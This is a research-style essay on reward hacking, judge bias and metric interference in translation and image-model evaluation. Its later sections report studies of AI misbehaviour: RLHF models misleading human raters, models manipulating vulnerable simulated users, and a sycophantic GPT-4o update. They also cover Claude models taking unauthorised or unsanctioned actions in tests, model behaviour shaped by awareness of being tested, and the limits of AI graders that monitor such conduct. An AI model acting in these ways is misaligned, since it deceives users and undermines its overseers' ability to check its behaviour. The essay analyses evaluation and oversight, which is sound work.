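The 2025 WMT competition compared an automatic ranking with human judgments across 16 language pairs. For most pairs, the automatic ranking combined five scores. Two came from GPT-4.1 and Command A, which graded translations using a prompt called GEMBA, and three came from the trained metrics MetricX, XCOMET-XL and CometKiwi-XL. The organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that some teams had tuned their systems on the same metrics. Some had used GEMBA as a training reward, although the organisers had included it partly to reduce the bias from such tuning.

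Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025) describes how Tencent built it from a seven-billion-parameter language model in two stages. Tencent first trained the model to imitate several expert systems. It then used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several translations of a text and learns to produce more translations like those that score above the group's average.

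*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scores used in training came from XCOMET-XXL and from GEMBA with the language model DeepSeek V3. Neither exactly matched an evaluator in the automatic ranking, but the ranking used XCOMET-XL, a smaller version of XCOMET-XXL, and two judges that applied the GEMBA method with other language models.

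The human results were lower. This table orders the machine systems by their average human score and gives Shy-hunyuan-MT's place:

| Place | Language pairs |
|---|---|
| 1st | English–Korean |
| 2nd | English–Chinese, English–Czech, English–Russian |
| 3rd | Czech–Ukrainian, English–Serbian |
| 4th | English–Icelandic, English–Italian, English–Ukrainian, Japanese–Chinese |
| 5th | Czech–German, English–Estonian, English–Maasai |
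| 7th | English–Japanese |
| 13th | English–Egyptian Arabic |
| 18th (last) | English–Bhojpuri |

Its median place was fourth. Kocmi and colleagues describe its human results as "considerably lower" than those of the top systems, but this is true for only some language pairs. It scored 63.2 out of 100 for Icelandic, compared with 77.6 for the best machine system, Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Italian, the difference between them was not statistically significant.

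For English–Czech, all three trained metrics (XCOMET-XL, MetricX and CometKiwi-XL) gave Shy-hunyuan-MT better scores than Gemini. On XCOMET-XL, Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 0.639 and Gemini 0.574. But both prompted judges graded Gemini slightly higher, and people also rated it higher, at 88.7 against 87.1 for Shy-hunyuan-MT. The trained metrics had enough influence on the combined ranking to put Shy-hunyuan-MT first.

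Interference doesn't explain every error in the ranking. For Egyptian Arabic, human evaluators gave Shy-hunyuan-MT only 3.2 out of 100, although the automatic ranking put it first. Kocmi and colleagues found that systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, which metrics that aren't told the target language would probably miss. For Maasai, the automatic ranking used only chrF++, a version of chrF that isn't among the training rewards the organisers name. Shy-hunyuan-MT still came first in that ranking, while human evaluators placed it fifth among the machine systems.

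The automatic ranking also helped decide which systems people would evaluate. The organisers first took the eight highest-ranked small open systems and then filled the remaining places, usually up to 18, from the top of the ranking. For systems left out, the automatic ranking became the official result. A good system that hadn't been tuned on these metrics could therefore miss out on human evaluation because a tuned system took its place.

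### Signs of the same problem in 2026

The 2026 results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces are consistent with continued interference. At ranking whole systems, chrF scored 0.890, while XCOMET-XXL scored 0.822 and COMETKiwi 0.724, possibly because developers often tune translation systems on XCOMET and COMETKiwi. COMETKiwi doesn't use references, so the unusual references in 2026 can't explain its low score, but it may have been a weaker metric for these texts. The figures compare evaluators rather than translation systems, so they don't show whether another system won the automatic ranking and then fell in the human one.

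The developers of Tencent's newer translation model, Hy-MT3, say that they need an evaluator "both to measure progress and to guide model development", and their main evaluator is their own TransRubric. The largest Hy-MT3 model scored 11.8 points higher than its predecessor on TransRubric but only 6.7 points higher on GEMBA with an OpenAI model as the judge. The larger gain is not evidence that TransRubric unfairly favours Hy-MT3, because TransRubric also spreads out the scores of other companies' models. The gap between Kimi-K3.1-Pro and Gemma4-31B is 10.1 points on TransRubric and 5.8 on GEMBA, almost exactly the same ratio.

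Teams now use prompted judges to choose translations as well as evaluate them. Wu and colleagues tested evaluators on sets of eight translations from the 2025 competition that people had scored. For English–Russian, Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the best translation 36% of the time, compared with 11% to 17.5% for the trained metrics in the results table and 12.5% for guessing. The team therefore used Gemini for its 2026 entry. If other teams do the same, future rankings by Gemini judges could become less reliable for the same reason that rankings by trained metrics did.

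### Image models trained on preference scores

Reward hacking occurs when the optimised score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Fréchet hacking is one example. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* studied reward hacking by training the image model Janus-Pro-1B for about 3,000 steps on different rewards. These came from HPS, a preference model; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present; and ORM, a multimodal language model that judges whether an image matches its prompt.

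Training on HPS raised HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered scores for depicting the right objects in the right arrangement. The images had vivid backgrounds and unnaturally saturated colours, and several metrics began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on either prompt-matching reward raised that reward but lowered scores for preference, aesthetics and image quality, and the images became simpler and less varied. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO made the changes steadier, but the colours remained oversaturated.

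Every version also produced structural errors, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To see whether reward models could detect such errors, the researchers assembled 202 pairs of images. Each pair had the same prompt, and human annotators had identified one image as free of artefacts and the other as containing them. The table shows how often each evaluator gave the clean image a higher score, with ties counted as half:

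| Evaluator | Accuracy | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 68% | 7 |
| UnifiedReward | 65% | 92 |
| Grounding DINO | 58% | 143 |
| ORM | 56% | 149 |
| HPS | 53% | 0 |
| Aesthetic Score | 42% | 0 |

HPS did little better than guessing, so training a generator on it provided almost no signal against these errors. Grounding DINO and ORM usually gave both images the same score. Combining such rewards doesn't help much with a fault that none of them detects.

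This test explains why training might not remove the artefacts, but doesn't establish that training caused them. Janus-Pro-1B is a small model and may have made many of the same errors before training. The paper gives examples of the errors but doesn't report human counts of them from before and after training. The evidence that training caused oversaturation is stronger, because preference models are known to favour vivid images.

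Newer reward models can have similar weaknesses. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, trained a generator on HPSv3 for 500 steps. When prompted for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball, the generator added a person the prompt hadn't mentioned, and the image still got a high HPSv3 score. In their experience, standard reward models place too much weight on bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and pictures of people. This is one example chosen by the developers of a competing method, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

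### Judges related to the models they judge

A prompted judge can interfere even if nobody used its scores in training. Pombal and colleagues cite evidence that language models tend to favour outputs from their own family, a bias known as self-preference. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), one of the studies they cite, found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more strongly.

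A judge may grade its own output highly because that output really is better, so a fair test of self-preference compares the judge's grades with human ratings of the same outputs. The 2025 WMT results for English–Czech allow a rough version of this test. As a judge, GPT-4.1 gave Gemini's translations 91.5 and its own 89.7, and people also preferred Gemini's. Command A graded its own translations lower than those of several competitors. Any self-preference was therefore too weak to make either judge rank itself first.

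The scores in *Hy-MT3* are more suspicious. TransRubric averages grades from two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and an OpenAI model. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash translated with extended reasoning, it got the highest TransRubric score, 94.1. On the OpenAI judge's grades alone, it came fourth, behind Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1-Sol and Kimi-K3.1-Pro. This is what self-preference would look like, but the OpenAI judge's scores for the top four systems were less than 0.6 points apart. Without human ratings of the same translations, either judge could be wrong.

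Bias can also pass through training data. Suppose a developer uses a large language model to write example answers, trains a smaller model on them and then asks the large model to judge the result. The smaller model may get higher grades for imitating the judge's phrasing and format. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem and found that judges favoured models trained on data from a related source. The judge and the source could be the same model or belong to the same family, or one could have been trained from the other.

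Preference leakage is harder to notice than self-preference because the judge and the evaluated model may come from different companies. To detect it, a developer has to know where the training data came from, and many models are trained on data generated by several others. Changing the judge's instructions wouldn't remove the connection between the judge and the evaluated model.

Using a judge to choose outputs can combine these problems. In their 2026 entry, Wu and colleagues generated translations with Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, then used Gemini 3.5 Flash to pick the best translation from each model and to choose between the two winners. They showed the judge each pair in both orders, but that wouldn't remove any preference for Gemini's own style.

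### When the improvement is real

Optimising a metric often improves outputs for people. Pombal and colleagues cite several human evaluations in which people preferred translations chosen by minimum Bayes risk decoding to ordinary output. The 2025 *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* describes Direct Quality Optimization, which trains a translation model on preferences predicted by a quality metric, and human evaluation confirmed that the translations improved. They also improved in languages not included in this training, which would be surprising if the model had learned only to exploit the metric's errors.

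The automatic ranking exaggerated Shy-hunyuan-MT's quality but correctly showed that it was unusually good for its size. Among open models with at most 20 billion parameters, it was the best in human evaluation for ten language pairs.

Image models can also improve despite signs of reward hacking. All the Janus-Pro versions trained on HPS, Grounding DINO or ORM scored higher than the original on the world-knowledge benchmark WISE. Training on HPS raised the overall score from 0.278 to 0.359 and the realism score from 0.355 to 0.452. These are automated scores, so they don't establish whether people would prefer the images. Ba and colleagues did ask people to compare images from their method, which trains on several rewards together. Its images won nearly 80% of the comparisons, although only 17% of images improved on all four automated scores the researchers tracked.

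Command A provides a direct comparison between automatic and human gains. The 2025 WMT competition included the standard model and CommandA-WMT, a version whose developers had used preference tuning and minimum Bayes risk decoding. The table gives five of the language pairs in which people scored both, along with Egyptian Arabic. A lower automatic rank is better, and human scores run from 0 to 100:

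| Language pair | Automatic rank, standard → tuned | Human score, standard → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 82.6 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 → 1.3 | 86.4 → 88.7 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 → 3.9 | 84.0 → 86.3 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 → 2.6 | 73.2 → 75.5 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 → 2.1 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 → 4.1 | 74.0 → 34.6 |

The automatic rank improved for all six language pairs, but the human score rose for only four. Czech–Ukrainian and Czech–German had similar automatic gains, yet people preferred the tuned version for one and the standard version for the other. The tuned version also differed in its training data and used an extra reasoning step, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the metrics. In Egyptian Arabic, the human score fell by more than half, possibly because the tuned version switched to standard Arabic, as other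 systems did. A developer looking only at the automatic ranks would not have seen the drop.

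## What evidence can support a claim that a generative model is better aligned?

Researchers use "aligned" for at least three claims about a generative model, and each claim needs its own evidence. A higher automated score can support any of them, but the support is weaker if developers used the same evaluator, or one that makes similar mistakes, to build the model.

### Three claims that share a word

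Some researchers call a generative model better aligned when its outputs match their prompts more closely. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use "alignment" this way in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, where they train image generators to draw four monkeys when the prompt asks for four. A higher score supports a claim of better alignment only if the evaluator can detect the relevant errors. CLIPScore, for example, can rise even when images still show the wrong number of objects.

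Others mean that people prefer the model's outputs, as in the title of the paper that introduced HPS, *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*. An automated evaluator can support this claim only if it still predicts raters' choices after developers have trained the model to score higher on it. Reward hacking can make those predictions fail. The raters also have to resemble the people who will use the model.

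Developers of language models often call a model aligned if it behaves as its makers and users intend, including in situations that nobody tested. Their evidence is usually graded conversations and tasks. Good grades support a claim of better alignment if the grader can recognise bad behaviour and the model behaves the same way outside the tests, but either assumption can be false.

A model can improve in one respect and get worse in another. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes an experiment that trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev only to raise a predicted preference score. A Gemini judge then compared its images with the original model's. The trained model remained competitive on aesthetics, but it won fewer than half the comparisons on prompt adherence, and that share fell as training continued.

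### Held-out and unlike evaluators

The simplest remedy for metric interference is to use a held-out evaluator, which assumes that its errors are unrelated to those of the evaluator that shaped the model. Pombal and colleagues tested this on the 2024 WMT competition, where a Tower model had used COMET to choose its translations. They used soft pairwise accuracy to measure how well several metrics ranked Tower against its competitors. COMET scored 0.828, while the held-out metrics MetricX, COMETKiwi and xCOMET scored between 0.820 and 0.822, so replacing COMET with any of them would not have helped. chrF has much less in common with COMET, but it scored only 0.596, so it was too inaccurate to use instead.

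Using several different kinds of evaluator makes it more likely that at least one will detect a fault. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) used COMETKiwi to choose the best of up to 1,024 translations by Qwen2.5 language models, then evaluated the chosen translations with six other metrics instead. For English–Icelandic, all the neural metrics rose as the number of candidates increased, even though many of the translations mixed in other languages, such as Chinese. The problem showed up in BLEU and chrF++, which fell for every model except the largest.

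For English–Japanese, the overlap metrics and the neural metrics disagreed again, but this time human annotators agreed with the neural metrics. Disagreement between different kinds of evaluators is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't show which one is right.

Judges from different companies can disagree too. In the FLUX.2-dev experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained model's images to the original model's in 50.7% of comparisons, while GPT-5.4 preferred them in 41.7%. When PickScore replaced the first reward model in training, the figures were 46.1% for Gemini and 51.7% for GPT-5.4. A developer would therefore have chosen a different reward model depending on which judge they used.

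Li and colleagues had a clearer result. In their method, a vision-language critic examines a generator's failed images and rewrites the prompts, and the generator learns from the corrections. Their main measure of prompt adherence used a judge from the same Qwen3-VL family as the critic, so they added a judge from another family, InternVL3.5, and GenEval, which uses an object detector. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the Qwen3-VL score rose from 19.6 to 30.7, the InternVL3.5 score from 35.4 to 47.9 and the GenEval score from 67.3 to 74.1. A bias shared by the critic and the Qwen judge is unlikely to explain all three gains.

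But a second judge may miss a fault if it measures the same thing as the first. In another test, Li and colleagues instructed the critic to add warm sunset light to every rewritten prompt. With an earlier training method, Qwen-Image's prompt-adherence score rose from 31.8 to 37.6, even though over 80% of its images had unrequested sunset light. The score measured whether requested things were present, not whether others had been added. Li and colleagues detected the change by asking a separate question about sunset light. With their own method, about 2% of images had it, close to the original rate.

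### Correcting an affected metric

Pombal and colleagues also developed MintAdjust, which corrects the affected metric without any human ratings. They applied it to the Tower model in three steps:

1. Take translations made without COMET's help, and score them with COMET and four other metrics: chrF, COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
2. Train a statistical model to predict each translation's COMET score from its other four scores.
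3. Score every competing system with the four metrics, and use the predicted COMET scores instead of the actual ones.

Suppose translations with a certain combination of scores on the four other metrics normally get 84 from COMET, but Tower's translations with the same combination get 88. MintAdjust would give them 84, which assumes that the extra four points are error. If using COMET to select translations made them better in a way the other metrics can't detect, the correction would remove a real improvement. The four metrics may also share some of COMET's errors, in which case the correction would be too small.

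MintAdjust's soft pairwise accuracy was 0.8278 over all system pairs that included Tower, compared with 0.8277 for uncorrected COMET. The gain was slightly larger when Tower's competitor was GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro, with accuracy rising from 0.6775 to 0.6846. There were only 32 such system pairs across 11 language pairs, so this gain equals about a quarter of one system pair.

Other versions did better, and training on all the other systems with only metrics that compare translations with a reference raised accuracy over all pairs to 0.866. But Pombal and colleagues found this version by trying many combinations on the same competition data, so it needs to be tested on data from another competition. A developer also has to know which metric interfered, and companies don't always disclose this.

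### Penalties for known exploits

Developers can also try to prevent reward hacking during training. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes first training FLUX.2-dev on a combination of predicted preference, prompt adherence and a check for unwanted additions. A review of 205 of the trained model's failures found two recurring exploits. The model added unrequested, garbled text, and it made images look like photographs even when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration.

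They built a detector for each exploit and used it as a veto. If an image has an above-average preference score of +1.2 but contains garbled text, the veto reduces the score to 0. An image with garbled text and a score of −0.5 keeps its score, and an image without garbled text gets no bonus. This design is meant to stop the model from earning rewards merely by satisfying the detector.

The table shows how often each judge preferred the trained model's images to the original's:

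| Treatment of the exploits | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| Detector result added to the reward | 52.6% | 47.3% |
| Veto | 63.5% | 56.7% |

The veto worked much better than adding the detector's result to the reward, but no better than having no penalty. It did change the kind of error. Clean text accounted for 9% of the wins by the model trained with the veto and 3% of the wins by the model trained without it. The two models also failed on mostly different prompts, and averaging their weights raised the win rates to 66.0% and 57.2%.

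Penalties like these assume that developers already know the exploits, that the detectors work and that the model won't find new exploits. The experiment tested the detectors on only one generator, with one training run for each version. The developers also chose the best of five checkpoints using the same judge and 1,000 prompts that produced the Gemini results. On 791 other prompts, the averaged model's win rate was 60.1%. The developers attribute the lower figure to simpler prompts, but choosing the checkpoint on the first set probably contributed.

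### Asking people again

A fresh human study avoids errors shared by automated evaluators, since people judge the new model's outputs directly. It assumes that the raters can recognise the quality in question and resemble the model's users. Tan and colleagues asked four bilingual annotators to score English–Japanese translations of 50 passages from 0 to 100:

| Qwen2.5 model size (billions of parameters) | One translation | Best of 1,024 by COMETKiwi |
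|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The scores rose for every model, so COMETKiwi's choices were better by human judgment as well as by related metrics. But fifty passages are too few for fine comparisons. Tan and colleagues wrote that smaller models choosing from 1,024 candidates consistently beat larger models producing one translation, but the 14-billion-parameter model led the largest model by only 0.4 points, and the smallest model didn't beat the 32-billion-parameter one.

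In blind votes on the public Arena leaderboard, the original FLUX.2-dev model scored 1,133 and the final trained version scored 1,202, each with a margin of error of 13 or 14 points. A 69-point lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons, so this is good evidence that Arena voters prefer the trained model. A version trained without the veto scored 1,190, which is too close to the final score to establish that the veto helped.

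The reward model had learned from earlier Arena votes, so the new votes tested whether it had learned Arena users' preferences. That is a fair test of a claim about those users, but weaker evidence about other people. Most of the developers also worked for the company that runs Arena, so a replication elsewhere would be useful.

### Combining a few human ratings with many automated ones

Developers can save money by having people rate a few outputs and using an automated judge for the rest. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for combining the two. It estimates the judge's average error on outputs that people have also rated, then subtracts that error from the judge's result on a much larger sample.

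Suppose a judge prefers a new model's output to the old model's in 70% of 10,000 comparisons. On another 400 comparisons, it again prefers the new model 70% of the time, but people prefer it only 62% of the time. The corrected win rate is:

70% + (62% − 70%) = 62%

The corrected estimate equals the human figure here only because the judge's win rate was the same on both samples. If that rate had been 75% on the large sample, the corrected estimate would have been 67%.

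The precision depends on how often the judge and people disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20% of the 400 comparisons, or 80. For the win rates to differ by eight points, the judge must have preferred the new model in 56 of these and people in 24. Scoring each disagreement as −1 or +1 and each agreement as 0 gives a variance of 0.20 − 0.08² = 0.194. The standard error is then:

√(0.194/400 + 0.70 × 0.30/10,000) = 2.2 percentage points

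The 400 human ratings alone would have a standard error of 2.4 points. Adding 10,000 automated comparisons therefore improves precision about as much as adding 67 human ratings. If the judge disagreed with people only 10% of the time, the standard error would fall to 1.6 points, the same as from more than 900 human ratings alone.

A worse judge can make the simple estimate less precise than one based on the human ratings alone. The best judge in Hu and colleagues' deliberately difficult test disagreed with people on about 26% of image pairs. At that rate, the standard error would be 2.6 points. A later version of the method avoids most of this problem by giving less weight to an unreliable judge. In the example with 20% disagreement, the best weight is about 0.58, which reduces the standard error to 2.0 points.

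The method can correct bias caused by metric interference, because it measures the judge's error on the new model's own outputs, but people have to rate a random sample of those outputs. If developers chose the 400 easiest comparisons, or reused a correction from an older model, the estimate could be wrong. The method also estimates only what the raters would have said about the large sample, including any mistakes they would have made.

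### When people approve of wrong answers

People can reward answers that sound right but are wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using programming problems and questions about long passages. They trained language models on rewards that stood in for human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct, which the researchers already knew.

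Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often than before, by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. A study that measured only approval would have recorded an improvement.

In 2025, Micah Carroll and colleagues disputed the experiment in a critique on the forum LessWrong. After reviewing the experiment's code, they argued that serious bugs had made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original effect. They still accepted that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The size of the effect in ordinary training is therefore uncertain.

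*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes language models trained on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. An average approval rating could easily hide such behaviour. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't establish how often this happens with real people.

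In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said the update had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward. Before the release, automated evaluations had looked good and users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

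These cases need different human evidence, not just more votes. When experts can check the answers, a study should report correctness separately from approval and give raters enough time and information to find mistakes. Flattery is harder to measure because a user who enjoys it may be the wrong person to judge whether it is appropriate.

### How developers assess their own language models

Similar problems affect the alignment assessments that developers publish for language models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a "system card" of test results with each major release. Its longer *Risk Report* (August 2026), on the risk of catastrophic harm, claims that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely given the results of the company's alignment assessment. That claim depends partly on how well the assessment's graders can recognise misaligned behaviour.

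Some of the graders are Claude models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, which was more than people could have read. For an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic said it used an AI agent because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly.

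A Claude grader, like any judge related to the model it grades, may share that model's blind spots. If training led both to treat some kind of unauthorised action as acceptable, the grader could fail to flag it. Using a judge from another developer would reduce that risk.

The search's results provide a limited check on how well it detects incidents. It found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity. But a search that caught only 70% of such incidents would find all four about a quarter of the time. The four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so finding them is little evidence of how well the search would detect other kinds of misbehaviour.

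The earlier search had missed one of the four because it left out some transcripts of runs with internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. A better grader wouldn't have helped, because it wouldn't have been given the missing transcripts.

Human checks can estimate a grader's error rate, but they are less useful when serious incidents are rare. Suppose people read 300 randomly chosen transcripts that Claude had passed and found no problems. The true rate of missed problems could still be as high as about 1%, or 92,000 cases in 9.2 million transcripts. This sample could help measure common faults like flattery, but it could not rule out a few dangerous incidents.

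Outside testers can find problems by running their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic investigated the transcripts in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which it published alongside an independent report. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It kept the rating at low in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

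METR reviewed Anthropic's argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of their alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The disagreement matters because limited capability keeps models safe only temporarily and isn't evidence that they are better aligned.

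Jurkovic and colleagues independently reviewed Anthropic's evidence but did not independently evaluate its models. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers disclosed that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions didn't change during the publication process.

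METR had more access when it reviewed another part of the report, on automated AI research, in November. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and a private version of the report, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Although the review didn't check the alignment grades, it shows how an outside evaluator can accept a developer's main conclusion and question part of the argument.

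Even a perfect grader can't show how a model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that it was treating a situation as a test. A judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or higher meant that this awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

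cheema credits Anthropic with measuring this awareness but objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how it changes behaviour. Awareness of a test could make a model behave better than it otherwise would. It could also make a model more reckless, if it believes that its actions have no real consequences. In the four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic's partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The size and direction of the effect determine how far readers should trust the grades.

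### What a paper should disclose

A reader can check a claim of better alignment only if the paper states which of the three meanings it uses and describes how the evaluators relate to the model. For most generative models, the paper should include:

- Every evaluator that influenced the model, including those used to filter data, write training examples, set rewards, choose a checkpoint or select final outputs. Exact versions matter because relatives such as XCOMET-XL and XCOMET-XXL can share errors.
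- The developer, model family and training data of each evaluator used for the final results, where known, and any overlap with the first group.
- The evaluators' instructions and individual scores, along with the outputs, so that other researchers can rescore them. An average can hide disagreements on single outputs.
- The number of training runs and how the developers chose the reported version, preferably with results on prompts that played no part in that choice.
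- The number of human raters, how the researchers recruited them, what they saw, what question they answered and how often they agreed. If the human sample corrects an automated score, the paper should explain how the researchers drew it.
- Known exploits and side effects, with their frequency before and after training. Li and colleagues' count of unrequested sunsets is a good example.

An alignment assessment of a language model should also identify the models that graded the behaviour, specify which transcripts they graded, and report how their grades compared with human grades on a random sample. That sample should include transcripts the graders passed as well as those they flagged, because reading only flagged transcripts can reveal false alarms but not missed problems. Outside reviewers should state what they could see and whether the developer could change or block their findings,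 as METR did.

Some of this information could help people misuse a model or reveal private conversations, so developers can't always publish it. But they can give an outside evaluator access to the transcripts and let that evaluator publish its own error estimates. Readers would then have to trust the evaluator, but wouldn't have to rely only on the company whose model is being tested.
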